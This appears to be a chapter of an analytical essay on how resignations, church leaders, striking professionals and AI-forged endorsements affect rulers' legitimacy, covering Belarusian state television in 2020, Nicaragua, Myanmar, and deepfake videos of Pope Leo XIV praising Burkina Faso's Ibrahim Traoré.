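At least six presenters on Belarusian state television resigned on 11 and 12 August 2020, according to RFE/RL's *Amid Election Protests, Belarusian State TV Presenters Are Walking Off The Job*. Most were not newsreaders. One had presented a cookery programme. Another, the comedian Andrey Makayonak, worked on a breakfast show and said it was hard to say "good morning" when the morning was bad. By 14 August at least 16 state media journalists had left, including Dmitry Semchenko, who led the reporters covering the president, and 160 had signed an appeal for the release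 of detained colleagues (European Federation of Journalists' *Belarus* (2020)).

The resignation of the newsreader Syarhey Kazlovich was especially hard to dismiss. Days earlier he had told viewers that aggressive young people had forced the police to fire rubber bullets. When Euronews asked him whether he had taken part in propaganda, he said yes (*'It was just lies, lies, lies'*, 2020). He expected trouble finding work at any of the three main channels, and he feared arrest. Like the official council in the earlier example, which almost never rebels, a man in his position is persuasive when he does speak against the government.

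Some of his colleagues had mixed motives. In *The time for compromise is past*, one employee told Belsat that resigning was the only way to clear her name with the public, and another said that people had begun harassing staff for working in state television. A resignation like this is weaker evidence about the election, but it shows that someone inside the broadcaster thought the public had turned against Lukashenko.

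On 17 August staff went on strike, demanding a new election, the release of political prisoners and an end to censorship. Belarus 1, the main channel, repeated the previous day's news for at least two hours (The Moscow Times, 2020), and Euronews reports that viewers also saw an empty studio. One radio station broadcast only music, sport and weather. About 300 employees eventually refused to work, and around 100 of them resigned.

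### Replacements from Russia

Ksenia Lutskina, the strike's coordinator, told Reuters that the first Russians flew in the next day and were offered about $2,000 a month, much more than the Belarusians had earned (Malay Mail, 2020). The Moscow Times' *Belarus TV Staffs Up With Kremlin-Funded Journalists* (2020) cites employees who counted at least two teams from RT, the Russian state-backed channel. One team consisted of a computer specialist, four technicians and a correspondent, Konstantin Pridybaylo, who had once worked in Belarusian television. Pridybaylo said he visited Belteleradio only to drink tea and coffee with friends. RT admitted to giving "some technical expertise", but Lukashenko thanked the channel for both journalists and technicians in an interview that RT broadcast on 1 September.

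Belteleradio needed technicians most. A senior official had told the staff that everyone was replaceable, but one employee thought this was true only of the writers and presenters. The employee said that nearly all the news division's video and lighting engineers had walked out. A handful of skilled people from abroad could therefore keep the channels on air.

Former staff noticed differences in what the channels broadcast. Reporters called the country "Belarussia", a form that sounds Russian. Lutskina said someone had altered the sound in one clip so that protesters seemed to be telling the opposition leader Maria Kolesnikova to go away. A former employee also found the coverage more hostile to protesters than before. These observations come from strikers, who had professional experience but also a grievance. Nobody seems to have asked ordinary viewers whether they noticed.

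The strike thus reduced state television's output very little. *Strike at Belarus' state TV erodes government control* (Karmanau, Associated Press, 2020) described it as a particularly painful blow, presumably because of what it revealed. But an estimated 200,000 people had rallied in Minsk the day before the strike began, so they already knew that others were angry. Presenters could have had more influence on Lukashenko's supporters, who relied on television. But those viewers were the least likely to hear why a presenter had left, because the presenters explained themselves on Instagram and Facebook while much of the internet was blocked. They would often have seen only a different person reading the news. Belarusians had independent channels on the messaging service Telegram, but nothing with the reach that Radio Veritas had in the Philippines.

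The analyst Franak Viacorka told Euronews that Lukashenko had lost popular faces and would need time to build up new ones. Lukashenko had that time because no senior manager had resigned and the security forces stayed loyal. Many strikers went back to work, some because they had loans to repay or were single parents.

### What happened to those who left

Lutskina and other former staff set out to create an alternative television channel on YouTube (Women Press Freedom, *Belarus*). The authorities arrested her, and in September 2022 a court sentenced her to eight years in prison for conspiring to seize power (Committee to Protect Journalists, 2022). Lukashenko pardoned her in August 2024, after nearly four years in prison, when she had a growing brain tumour (Committee to Protect Journalists, *Belarusian journalist Ksenia Lutskina released after serving nearly four years in prison*, 2024).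 He also pardoned Dzmitry Luksha, a former state television reporter convicted of "discrediting Belarus", at the same time (Committee to Protect Journalists). By April 2025 Lutskina was living in Lithuania (The New Indian Express, *Belarus crackdown on journalists*, 2025).

The government also punished people who had not joined the strike. Reporters Without Borders' *Belarus media purge now reaching into propaganda apparatus* (2023) describes a former manager who was under house arrest although she had changed jobs just before the protests, and a producer who lost his job on suspicion of criticising the authorities in private. Lukashenko had replaced the strikers within days, but dismissals for suspected disloyalty were still creating vacancies three years later. By then state media were short of staff, as the dean of the state university's journalism faculty said on television.

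### Presenters who cannot resign

A synthetic presenter is a computer-generated figure that reads a script in an artificial voice. Xinhua, China's state news agency, introduced its first in 2018 and a female one in 2019. According to *AI anchors as transmitters of public diplomacy*, Xinhua modelled them on its own journalists, uses newer versions on YouTube and X, and does not always label them clearly. *Indian and Southeast Asian broadcasters embrace AI news presenters* describes openly political clips with synthetic presenters, one attacking the US government for failing to act on gun violence and another promoting cooperation between the United States and China.

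Some evidence suggests that audiences accept AI presenters. In *Artificial intelligence versus human news anchors*, Breviglieri, Guerreiro and Loureiro showed 152 people a video with an AI presenter and 154 people the same video with a human one, and found similar levels of trust. However, the first group also read a description of personalised news, which may have raised or lowered their trust. A single video also cannot show whether viewers would become attached to an AI presenter over ten years, as they do to a human one. Elia Powers studied which AI presenters young adults would choose and found that they favoured those who looked like themselves or like typical broadcasters. A government could therefore give each region or ethnic group its own presenter at little cost.

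Viewers may not always know that a presenter is synthetic. The Express Tribune reports that Britain's Channel 4 made a documentary about AI and jobs with a synthetic presenter and revealed this only at the end. The channel evidently expected to fool many viewers, though the report doesn't give a figure for how many were fooled.

Synthetic presenters would let a ruler facing a strike restore broadcasts even faster than RT's technicians did. They need no lighting or camera crew, and software can write their scripts. Somebody still has to run the system, but a few loyal people could do that.

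A ruler could also use AI to hide the refusal. Polish viewers noticed the boycott because familiar actors were missing, and even then old recordings misled some into thinking a boycotting actor had gone back to work. A broadcaster with a synthetic copy of its best-known newsreader could keep the copy on air after the newsreader resigned, though without consent this would be a forgery. The newsreader would then have to persuade the public that the one on television was fake, perhaps while the internet was down.

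A human presenter who stays on air gives viewers a little reassurance about the government, since she could have walked out. A government that replaced her with a presenter viewers knew was synthetic would lose that reassurance, but it would no longer have to fear that a man like Kazlovich would resign and explain why. After August 2020, Lukashenko might well have thought this a good trade.

### Avatars for journalists in danger

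Journalists under threat have used the same technology for protection. Appearing on camera became dangerous after Venezuela's disputed 2024 presidential election, so reporters started Operación Retuit. They gathered and checked the news as before, but two AI avatars, La Chama and El Pana, presented it. Malý and Staunæs, in *Synthetic dissidents*, argue that repression works by linking words to a person the state can punish, and that an avatar makes this harder. The Belarusian opposition used the idea more satirically when it presented an AI chatbot, Yas Gaspadar, as an election candidate. Its leader, Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, pointed out that the chatbot could not be arrested.

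The avatars have the same weakness as Sudan's partly anonymous Professionals Association. Unlike with Kazlovich, viewers cannot see what the people behind La Chama have to lose. They may guess that the reporters are in danger, but they have to judge the avatar mainly by whether its reports prove true.

Malý and Staunæs also doubt that avatars do much to build trust or organise an opposition, and warn that governments can create imitations. A fake La Chama could mix invented stories with real ones until viewers stopped believing both the original and the copy. To disown the copy in person, the reporters would have to reveal the faces they had used the avatar to hide.

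## Nicaragua and Myanmar: legitimacy withdrawn, regime still in power

Like Lukashenko, the rulers of Nicaragua and Myanmar have outlasted a public refusal by people their governments relied on. Most of the rulers in the earlier cases eventually lost power, and anyone who studied only those cases would overestimate the influence of bishops and doctors, because fewer historians study condemnations that change nothing. In Nicaragua, the Catholic bishops lost a conflict with President Daniel Ortega that began in 2018. In Myanmar, much of the medical profession refused to work for the generals who seized power in 2021. Ortega and the leader of Myanmar's coup were both still in office in late 2026.

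### Nicaragua's bishops as mediators

Ortega had once bargained for the church's approval. The Catholic hierarchy opposed the left-wing Sandinista government he led in the 1980s, and the most prominent critic among the bishops was Miguel Obando y Bravo, the archbishop of Managua. The two men later made peace. In 2006, shortly before the election that returned Ortega to the presidency, Sandinista deputies helped pass a total ban on abortion, which the bishops wanted. This was close to the exchange of policy for approval that Greif and Rubin describe. But Obando had retired by then, and the bishops who replaced his generation owed Ortega much less.

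In April 2018 a change to pensions set off protests in Nicaragua, and police and armed government supporters shot demonstrators. Ortega needed mediators the protesters would talk to, so he accepted the bishops, who opened a national dialogue on 16 May. In doing so he publicly accepted that they could judge between him and his opponents. The bishops then proposed an early election. This meant asking Ortega to give up power sooner, so they no longer looked neutral to him, and on 7 July he refused.

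Two days later a pro-government crowd attacked senior clergy at a church in Diriamba, south of the capital. Among them were Cardinal Leopoldo Brenes, his auxiliary bishop Silvio Báez, and the nuncio (the pope's ambassador), Waldemar Sommertag. The same week gunmen besieged a Managua church where students had taken shelter, and killed two of them. On 19 July Ortega told a rally that the bishops were part of a plot to overthrow him. By then his forces had cleared most of the protesters' barricades. The repression killed more than 300 people in all.

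The bishops had the moral authority that the Philippine bishops had in 1986, but no one of Enrile's or Ramos's standing deserted the Nicaraguan government. The talks may even have helped Ortega by giving him several weeks to organise his supporters. It is hard to blame the bishops for this, because they could not have known in May that the police and army would hold together.

### Bishop Álvarez and the expulsion of the clergy

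Báez left the country in 2019 after threats to his life. The government expelled Sommertag in 2022. Rolando Álvarez, the bishop of Matagalpa, kept criticising the government, and that August it closed his Catholic radio stations. Police surrounded his residence for two weeks and then arrested him. On 9 February 2023 the government put 222 political prisoners on a plane to the United States, but Álvarez refused to board. The next day a court sentenced him to more than 26 years in prison for treason and took away his citizenship.

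His refusal was an extreme costly signal. Because he had chosen prison over exile, nobody could say that he criticised Ortega for comfort or advantage. He was also becoming an embarrassment to the government, which sent him to Rome in January 2024 with another bishop, Isidoro Mora, and 17 priests and seminarians. Police had arrested Mora the month before, just after he told a congregation that the bishops were praying for Álvarez. In November 2024 the government expelled Carlos Herrera, the president of the bishops' conference, who had complained about a mayor playing loud music outside his cathedral during Mass.

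Ortega's government has also shut down more than 5,000 private organisations since 2018, including the Jesuit order, whose university it confiscated in 2023. It has expelled hundreds of clergy and members of religious orders, according to *¿Por qué los líderes evangélicos de Nicaragua apoyan el fin de las elecciones?* (2026), in the Costa Rican newspaper La Nación. Martha Patricia Molina, a lawyer who documents abuses against the church, counts more than 28,000 banned processions since 2019 (Heredia, *Cristofascismo en Nicaragua*, 2026). Processions were one of the few occasions when thousands of Nicaraguans could still see one another gather for something other than the ruling party, so the government has reason to ban them even if nobody mentions politics.

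Four of the nine members of the bishops' conference now live in exile. The conference announced new leaders on 11 November 2026 without consulting the exiles. Rafael Aragón, a Dominican priest whom the authorities have kept out of Nicaragua since 2019, told a newspaper that Ortega's wife and co-president, Rosario Murillo, wants to control the bishops by pressing those at home and sidelining those abroad. Aragón opposes the government, and the bishops may have had practical reasons for going ahead without the exiles. Other churchmen have not treated the exiles as outsiders. The bishops of Central America told the expelled clergy that they were not alone, according to InfoVaticana's *Los obispos de Centroamérica a los sacerdotes expulsados de Nicaragua* (2026). The Nicaraguan bishops' visit to the pope had to wait because too many of them were in exile, according to *Zu viele im Exil* (2026),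 from the Catholic news site kath.net.

The bishops who remain have strong reasons to keep quiet, so their silence is weaker evidence that an election was honest. In the earlier example, the bishops' silence lowered a voter's suspicion of a stolen election from 50% to 38%. Suppose that fear of exile makes them ten times less likely to condemn any election, stolen or honest. Their silence then lowers her suspicion only to 49%. A condemnation would still raise it to 95%, but she would almost never hear one. Ortega therefore has little church criticism to worry about, but he has also lost most of the benefit he once got from a respected church's silence.

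The government still seems to want some appearance of normality. Molina says the retired bishop Juan Abelardo Mata cannot move about freely, yet pro-government media have shown him giving an interview and shopping in a supermarket. She thinks the pictures are meant to confuse people about how the government treats him.

Nicaraguans with a phone can still hear Bishop Álvarez in exile. Feitosa's *Bispo perseguido por Ortega reencontra sacerdotes exilados* (2026) reports that he met exiled Nicaraguan priests in Rome at the end of November or the start of December 2026. But from exile he cannot lend a parish hall, collect evidence through his priests or stand in front of a police line, all of which Cardinal Sin's church did in 1986.

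### Pastors, generals and customs duties

Other religious leaders have been willing to endorse Ortega. In August 2026 evangelical pastors publicly supported a constitutional reform that lengthened his term (Rojas, *Evangelical Pastors Back Nicaragua Constitutional Reform Bill*, 2026), and evangelical leaders appeared in the National Assembly to back it. La Nación asks whether the churches really support the government, given that it can cancel their legal status and pressures religious bodies not to interfere. By Greif and Rubin's test the pastors' approval confers little legitimacy, since Nicaraguans have seen clergy punished for refusing. It may still matter to members of those churches, who form a large minority and never took instruction from Catholic bishops. It also lets the government say its quarrel is with a few disloyal priests rather than with Christianity. Murillo went further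 on Ortega's 81st birthday, comparing him to a prophet and calling him a "son of God".

The assembly passed the reform on 1 September. It bars "traitors to the homeland" from public office and from leading a party, according to Christian Daily International's *Nicaragua advances constitutional reform that would bar ‘traitors to the homeland’ from elections*. *Nicaragua’s Latest Electoral Crackdown Leaves Region Looking for Answers* (Colón, 2026) adds that it extends the presidential term from six years to seven and postpones the next election to 2028. In July Ortega had said there would be no more elections, but the government has since retreated from that. Although he has jailed or exiled every serious rival, he apparently still prefers to hold some kind of vote.

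The clause most relevant to the government's survival gives the heads of the army and police seven-year terms too. Analysts doubt that Murillo could control them if Ortega died. Catholic Culture's *Analysts link persecution of Church in Nicaragua to regime’s succession strategy* reports that two foreign-policy analysts see the treatment of the church as part of the same preparation for a succession. That is plausible, because a ruler's claim is weakest during a succession and an independent bishop's opinion would count for most then. By Przeworski's reasoning, the generals will also be watching one another most closely at that point.

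Foreign governments have not penalized Nicaragua heavily for the expulsions. The United States has imposed visa restrictions on more than 2,000 Nicaraguan officials, and President Trump imposed tariffs but exempted goods covered by the regional free trade agreement. Nicaragua has left the Organization of American States and several United Nations bodies after critical reports. Dora María Téllez, an exiled former leader of a Sandinista splinter party, told Colón that "naming and shaming no longer works" and that only economic penalties, or penalties affecting their family, would get the attention of Daniel Ortega and Rosario Murillo.

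### Myanmar's doctors walk out

Myanmar's army took power on 1 February 2021 and detained the elected leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, whose party had won a landslide three months before. The commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, claimed that the election had been fraudulent. He thus accepted that a ruler must win a fair vote and disputed only whether his opponents had.

Two days later staff at about 70 hospitals and medical departments stopped work. Their organisers announced that they would obey no order from an illegitimate regime. They rejected the regime's legitimacy more directly than the Sudanese doctors had in 2018, and the strikers worked for the state. Teachers, railway workers, bank staff and engineers followed, in what became known as the Civil Disobedience Movement. Its supporters later estimated that around 400,000 of roughly a million public employees had taken part, but no neutral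 body could count them. The figure for schools is firmer. By May 2021 the junta had suspended more than 125,000 of some 430,000 teachers, according to an official of the teachers' federation.

A refusal on this scale also stopped much of the state from working, and ordinary people suffered most. Public hospitals closed wards, and a severe wave of Covid-19 reached the country that summer. A spokesman for the junta accused the doctors of killing people in cold blood. Many of the doctors were treating patients in charity clinics or in secret, so their reputation did not suffer as that of striking Sudanese doctors had in 2016. The army had its own hospitals and doctors, so the strike hardly affected the people the strikers most needed to influence.

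The junta made it a crime to encourage public employees to disobey, punishable by up to three years in prison. By the middle of 2021 it had issued warrants for about 400 doctors and published their photographs. It arrested many, evicted strikers from state housing and cancelled doctors' licences, whereas Pinochet's 1981 decree had left Chile's doctors free to practise. The junta later closed private hospitals in Mandalay that employed striking doctors. Strikers therefore had to surrender, emigrate or go to an area outside the army's control, and thousands chose one of the last two.

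Although the strike faded, some doctors and teachers who would not return to work moved to areas the army does not control and built clinics and schools for the resistance. The resistance had formed a rival government and taken up arms after the army shot peaceful demonstrators. The army lost large areas in 2023 and 2024. It has survived, but it does not govern all of Myanmar.

### The monks and the generals

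Nearly nine in ten people in Myanmar are Buddhist, and rulers traditionally show their right to govern by supporting monks and building pagodas. Monks can publicly withdraw their approval by turning their alms bowls upside down and refusing gifts from soldiers, which deprives the soldiers of religious merit. Thousands of monks did so in 2007, and the army raided their monasteries.

The United States Institute of Peace noted in 2021 that monks were again marching with other protesters. The senior clergy did not act together. The official, state-supervised council of senior monks reportedly suspended its work that March in distress at the killings but did not break with the junta. Sitagu Sayadaw, perhaps the country's most revered preacher, continued to appear with Min Aung Hlaing. In 2023 the general gave a state honour to Ashin Wirathu, a monk notorious for preaching against Muslims, and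 consecrated a giant marble Buddha in the capital.

Buddhist monks have no equivalent of a bishops' conference, which can vote on a joint text and send it to every pulpit. So a monastery that opposed the generals spoke mainly for itself, and the generals could always find another whose abbot would accept their gifts. Sitagu's support was probably worth more to them than the council's would have been, because he had a following the state had not created. He also lost respect among opponents of the coup, as Greif and Rubin would expect of a legitimator who comes to look like part of the regime. Soldiers are the most important audience here. Many are devout, and when a respected monk receives their commander, they have a reason to think that killing on the commander's orders can be forgiven.

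### An election and the search for recognition

The army's own principle of legitimacy eventually required it to hold a vote. Min Aung Hlaing dissolved Suu Kyi's party in 2023 and held an election in stages in December 2025 and January 2026, which the army's allied party won easily. Fighting prevented voting in many townships, and critics called the election a sham. Min Aung Hlaing became president in April 2026, and Associated Press' *Myanmar's leader accuses Southeast Asian bloc of unfair treatment* (2026) reports that he has since visited five neighbouring states to win political legitimacy.

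These visits were aimed at the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), Myanmar's regional bloc. ASEAN adopted a five-point peace plan after the coup and has barred Myanmar's leaders from its summits for failing to carry it out. In August the Thai prime minister urged the other members to reconsider, according to Burma News International's *Despite Thai Push, Myanmar Junta Unlikely to Gain Full ASEAN Acceptance*. They did not, and Myanmar Now's *Myanmar's Min Aung Hlaing remains barred from ASEAN summit despite assuming presidency* (2026) called their decision a blow to Min Aung Hlaing's efforts. On 15 November ASEAN's leaders repeated that he had made too little progress.

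Min Aung Hlaing answered in parliament three days later that the statement reflected the personal views of some leaders, and that his government would review its relations with the bloc. His government then called ASEAN's decision "unfair and imbalanced" and denied holding any political prisoners, although the United Nations says that thousands of people are still in jail (The Straits Times, *Myanmar’s army-backed government calls ASEAN decision ‘unfair and imbalanced’*, 2026). These responses suggest that he cares about the invitation. ASEAN's approval is attractive because ASEAN has shown that it can withhold it. Yet the refusal has not threatened his hold on power, and he can still deal with Thailand or Vietnam separately.

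He depends more on China and Russia. Russia sells him aircraft, and China has pressed rebel groups on its border to stop fighting, which helped the army recover from its defeats. Above all, the army has stayed united. Thousands of soldiers have deserted, but no senior commander has defected with a large force. Officers live apart from civilians, own shares in the army's businesses and could expect trials if they lost. Mainwaring concedes that a united army can keep a government with very little legitimacy in power, and this fits Myanmar better than any of the other cases.

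The two regimes survived in different ways. Ortega had few bishops to deal with and could expel them from Nicaragua. Min Aung Hlaing could not deport Myanmar's whole medical profession, so he accepted the collapse of much of the health service, which he could tolerate because most of the harm fell on others.

### Churches, professions and protest in the cross-national data

Two failures, like two successes, are too few to show how such movements usually do. USIP built a dataset of 183 nonviolent campaigns between 1945 and 2013 that aimed to overthrow a regime or drive out a foreign army. Religion contributed to 58% of them, sometimes only through symbols or hymns. Campaigns supported by religious institutions were more than twice as likely to reach their goals as those without such support.

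However, only 16 campaigns had such support, and most of those involved the Catholic Church. With so few cases, the size of the advantage is uncertain. If, hypothetically, 40% of the other campaigns succeeded, "twice as likely" would mean about 13 successes in 16. The 95% confidence interval for that success rate is 54% to 96%, so campaigns with such support could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.4 times as likely to succeed.

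The more serious difficulty is that churches choose which movements to support. Bishops have less to fear from joining a movement when they can see it is likely to win. Suppose that 50 of 200 movements are strong and succeed 80% of the time, while the other 150 are weak and succeed 20% of the time. Suppose also that a church backs 20 of the strong movements and 5 of the weak ones, and that its support has no effect on whether they succeed.

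| | Successes with church support | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong movements | 16 of 20 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Weak movements | 1 of 5 (20%) | 29 of 145 (20%) |
| All movements | 17 of 25 (68%) | 53 of 175 (30%) |

The supported movements succeed more than twice as often, as in USIP's data, even though the church has contributed nothing to their success. A researcher could correct for this by comparing movements of equal strength, but nobody can measure a movement's strength very well before it wins.

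Evidence about protests in general points to the same problem. *(Un)organized protest* (Vullers, Bakken and colleagues, 2026) records which organisations took part in 32,131 protest events in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and finds that organisations were more often present at events with over 1,000 people. They may have drawn the crowds or joined because the crowds were already large. *What determines the duration of protest events* finds that protests in Africa last longer when students, unions or professional associations take part, but longer protests also give associations more time to join.

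Nepstad's *Religious Support for Civil Resistance Movements* (2021) examines 99 struggles against authoritarian governments to find combinations of conditions that led to success. She concludes that movements can win without religious leaders, but that such leaders can supply money and buildings, put pressure on a regime through contacts abroad, and make it easier for soldiers to defect. According to the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict's summary of her work, religious leaders tend to side with protesters when the regime gives their institution no benefits, when repression is indiscriminate, and when they are close to its victims. This could make their support look more effective than it is, even if they aren't backing likely winners. Indiscriminate repression may anger the whole population as well as the bishops, and that anger could bring down the government with or without them.

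The clearest findings about professional bodies concern the years after an uprising. Pinckney, Butcher and Braithwaite (2022), in *Organizations, Resistance, and Democracy*, studied uprisings in Africa from 1990 to 2015. Countries were more democratic two to three years afterwards if trade unions, religious bodies or professional associations had taken part. The link was strongest for organisations that were old and independent of both the state and the opposition. It was weaker for political parties, which made the outcome worse in some versions of the analysis. The proposed explanation is that a party may lose interest in democracy once it holds office, whereas a doctors' association does not expect to hold office and still needs protection from those who do. In Zambia, a former union leader won the presidency in 1991 with the unions' help and soon turned against them. These findings do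 not show that professionals make a ruler more likely to fall, and Sudan had a coup even though many professionals took part in its uprising.

These studies suggest that security forces matter more than churches or professions. *The Pillars of Protest*, a review by Dahl, Gjerløw and Rudolfsen for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, cites an estimate that nonviolent campaigns are 46 times more likely to succeed if they cause large-scale defections among soldiers and police. This is probably an odds ratio, because 46 times any chance above about 2% would be more than 100%. An odds ratio of 46 would raise a campaign's chance of success from 30% to about 95%. Reverse causation inflates the estimate, since soldiers also tend to join the side that is already winning, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. A church may therefore have the most influence by winning over soldiers, which the Nicaraguan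 bishops and the Burmese doctors failed to do.

USIP's data also stop in 2013, before either of those defeats. Dahl and colleagues report that pro-democracy campaigns have become more common but less successful. They also describe an unpublished analysis in which nonviolent protest reliably led towards democracy only between about 1980 and 2010, a period that includes the Philippine, Polish and Chilean cases. Possible reasons for the decline include smaller crowds, less varied tactics and governments that use surveillance to pick out leaders before a movement grows.

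## Forged endorsements: the false papal speech for Burkina Faso's ruler

When Ortega lost the bishops' support, he turned to evangelical pastors, who had to agree to praise him, but a ruler can be praised in a forged endorsement without anyone's agreement. In May 2025, a 36-minute YouTube video seemed to show Pope Leo XIV, who had been pope for nine days, praising Captain Ibrahim Traoré, the military ruler of Burkina Faso.

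Traoré took power in a coup in September 2022. He promised to restore democracy within two years, then extended his rule by five. He also promised to contain Islamist insurgents, but the Africa Center, a research institute of the US Defense Department, counts 17,775 deaths linked to them in roughly his first three years, compared with 6,630 in the three years before. Having neither held an election nor improved security, he presents himself as the heir of Thomas Sankara, the anti-colonial president who died in a coup in 1987. Praise from famous foreigners helps him make that claim, because it suggests the world has recognised a new African leader.

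### The footage, the lips and the voice

On 12 May 2025 Pope Leo XIV spoke to journalists in Italian about press freedom and did not mention Africa. According to Vatican News' *Fake message to President of Burkina Faso attributed to Pope* (2025), the fake video's makers took footage of that audience and altered his lip movements to match an English script. Full Fact's *Clip of Pope Leo XIV addressing Burkina Faso leader is fake* (2025) matched the moments in the two videos when he shuffles his papers and looks up. *A fake viral video of Pope Leo XIV*, by the West African fact-checking group DUBAWA, names a different papal speech as the source, probably by mistake.

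In the video, the false pope calls Traoré "son of African soil, defender of his people" and says he has read Traoré's letter many times. *Il falso discorso del Papa in risposta a una finta lettera* (Bono, 2025) reports that the letter was also forged. The forger, writing as Traoré, asked whether the new pope would walk with Africa or become a prisoner of politics. Anyone who had seen the letter was expecting a reply, so each forgery made the other more believable. Traoré had not disowned the letter by 27 May.

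The video had many flaws. Leo holds the same two sheets of paper for 36 minutes, music plays behind him, and the voice pronounces Traoré's name differently in successive sentences. Catholic News Service (CNS) said the voice also lacks the pope's accent. Dominic Lees, a specialist in generative AI, told Full Fact that forgers often use music to hide a poor voice clone, and that this voice lacked the echo of a real room. Full Fact thought the voice was very likely cloned but could not rule out an actor.

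### How the fiction label disappeared

The first upload, on 17 May, carried YouTube's standard notice that the sound or pictures had been significantly edited or digitally generated. The description also called the video "a work of fiction inspired by the life of Ibrahim Traoré", but only after a long wall of text, according to DW's *Fact check* (2025). CNA's *Fact check* (2025) reports that the video had nearly a million views by 19 May.

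The fiction notice was in the YouTube description rather than the video file, so people who copied the video left the notice behind, intentionally or not. The Facebook page Ghanaba News added its name to the start and end of a copy and told readers that the pope was backing Traoré. By 21 May, a copy on another Facebook page had at least 27,800 likes and 13,500 shares, and a screenshot was circulating in a WhatsApp group.

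Viewers can believe a fake even when its label stays in place. *Pope Leo XIV subject of AI hoax videos* (Rousselle, 2025) describes a YouTube channel of invented papal sermons with 25 videos and almost a million views. Every video carried YouTube's label, yet viewers thanked the Pope for his words.

Vatican News published its correction on 21 May, in several languages. It named the video and the channel, explained that the lip movements had been altered, and reminded readers that the Vatican's website has the full text of every papal speech. Vatican News did not comment on whether Traoré ought to govern. YouTube later deleted the channel, but people were still sharing the Ghanaba News copy when Full Fact wrote about it on 6 June.

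### Songs from stars who never sang them

Traoré's supporters had used such tools before. ADF Magazine's *Concern grows as deepfakes spread misinformation* (2023) reported that activists had spread videos made with Synthesia, a commercial AI video generator. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts target West Africa with AI-generated content promoting Putin* (2024) described accounts that praised him with what seemed to be AI narration.

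Far more forgeries appeared in the spring of 2025. France 24's *Hundreds of deepfake music videos are celebrating the president of Burkina Faso* (2025) counted at least 294 false music videos on 127 YouTube channels, with more than 8.6 million views in total. At least fifteen were versions of one song, "God Protect Ibrahim Traoré". In one, an imitation of Rihanna calls for "five more years of soldier's rule", the length of Traoré's extension. The pictures looked like a video game, but a Ghanaian influencer with 2.7 million followers reported that Beyoncé had stopped a concert in New York to bless Traoré.

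Few people look to a pop star to judge who has the right to govern, so these songs were mostly publicity. The pope's forged speech was closer to the endorsements in earlier sections, since he has moral authority and seldom praises a military ruler. Catholics are a minority in Burkina Faso, but in the forged speech he also admitted the church's part in colonialism, which could appeal to non-Catholics.

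### Who made the videos

HumAngle's *The Deepfakes Moving Africa Carry European Fingerprints* is the best-known investigation of the papal video. It links Pan African Dreams, the channel that posted the video, to two others that focus on Traoré and list France as their location. All three introduced themselves with "Welcome to …", and seven videos collected for the analysis came out within ten days. HumAngle used an AI language model to compare the channels' descriptions and some transcripts, and its output attributed the channels to one team. HumAngle concluded that the motive was probably advertising money, because advertisements ran during the videos.

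This evidence is weak. "Welcome to" is a common way to introduce a channel, a language model's output is not an established test of authorship, and channel owners can disguise their location. HumAngle also found none of the payment features that would have confirmed the channels were earning money. ADF Magazine later repeated the French origin as fact.

One of the songs is better documented because the man who says he made it has talked about it. Oguji Nnamdi Kenneth, a Nigerian admirer of Traoré, said in BBC's *Burkina Faso* (2025) that his R. Kelly video had earned him $2,000 from YouTube and that he was not trying to deceive anyone. France 24 interviewed a Nigerian creator, apparently the same man, who began making videos out of admiration and then charged about $1,000 for each one that others ordered. He did not answer questions about who was paying him. An admirer can therefore also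 make such videos for money, possibly from clients with political aims.

Some sources say the state directed the campaign. The Africa Center gives the most specific account, saying that Traoré's two brothers run the government's online campaigns with help from Russian advisers. It includes the false papal endorsement among the results but gives no evidence of who made the video. In AFP's *Fake AI videos of R. Kelly, pope spread cult of Burkina junta* (2025), an anonymous Burkinabè communications specialist described a "digital army" that works for the junta, the Rapid Communication Intervention Battalions. The specialist said that others were joining in for money and ruled out direct Russian links, but an American researcher and a Nigerian journalist told AFP that there were Russian connections.

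The timing suggests the government may have been involved. On 27 April 2025 the state news agency announced that people worshipped Traoré around the world, and three days later the authorities held a "global day" of support for him. Most of the songs appeared in early May. Samba Dialimpa Badji, who studies disinformation in Norway, told France 24 that the campaign was clearly coordinated but that he could not prove the government was behind it. PlaneteAfrique's *Désinformation au Burkina* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders has since accused the defence minister of ordering the invention of a false rumour, though not of commissioning deepfakes.

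Nobody has shown who made the papal video. Money is a likely motive, but the state could have directed its production. The junta could benefit from such videos without commissioning them, because its online supporters could spread whatever fans and businessmen produced.

### Whether viewers believed it

A view shows only that somebody started a video, and comments show a little more. One viewer of the papal speech wrote that they had waited all their life to hear this from a pope, and CNA found hundreds of similar messages. But viewers who were moved are more likely to comment, and France 24 could not tell whether the comments under the R. Kelly song came from real people.

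When a British-Nigerian singer shared a fabricated speech by Traoré on LinkedIn, many commenters thought it was real, but a sizeable group recognised it as fake and liked it anyway. New Lines Magazine's *Africa's AI Strongmen* quotes one viewer who wrote, "If this is AI, then let AI lead us." These viewers agreed with the speech's message about Africa's poverty and foreign exploitation. A fake speech by Traoré can therefore appeal even to people who know it is fake, whereas a speech by the pope has value as an endorsement only if he really gave it.

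*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines more systematically how people judge such material, using 106 popular comments under a March 2024 post with a fabricated recording of Sudan's General Burhan. Only about 10% mentioned AI. Most commenters distrusted the post, but mainly because its story clashed with their politics. In *Making Sense of AI-Generated Disinformation*, Wack and Prochaska (2026) showed 7,000 Kenyans a fabricated clip of presidential candidates discussing a corrupt scheme, accompanied by comments that were more or less sceptical. The comments shaped how people interpreted the clip. The grateful messages under the papal speech may therefore have made it more convincing to later viewers.

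No survey seems to have measured opinion of Traoré before and after these videos. He was already popular abroad months before most of the songs appeared. According to a Nigerian columnist cited in DUBAWA's *Inside the AI-driven propaganda elevating Burkina Faso’s leader, Ibrahim Traore*, he probably received the loudest ovation of any guest at the inauguration of Ghana's president in January 2025. DUBAWA also reports that Sheikh Ibrahim Daurawa, a well-known Islamic scholar in Kano, Nigeria, praised Traoré in a Friday sermon on 23 May. It treats the sermon as a result of the propaganda, which would mean that forged endorsements helped produce a real one, but the sheikh may have had other reasons.

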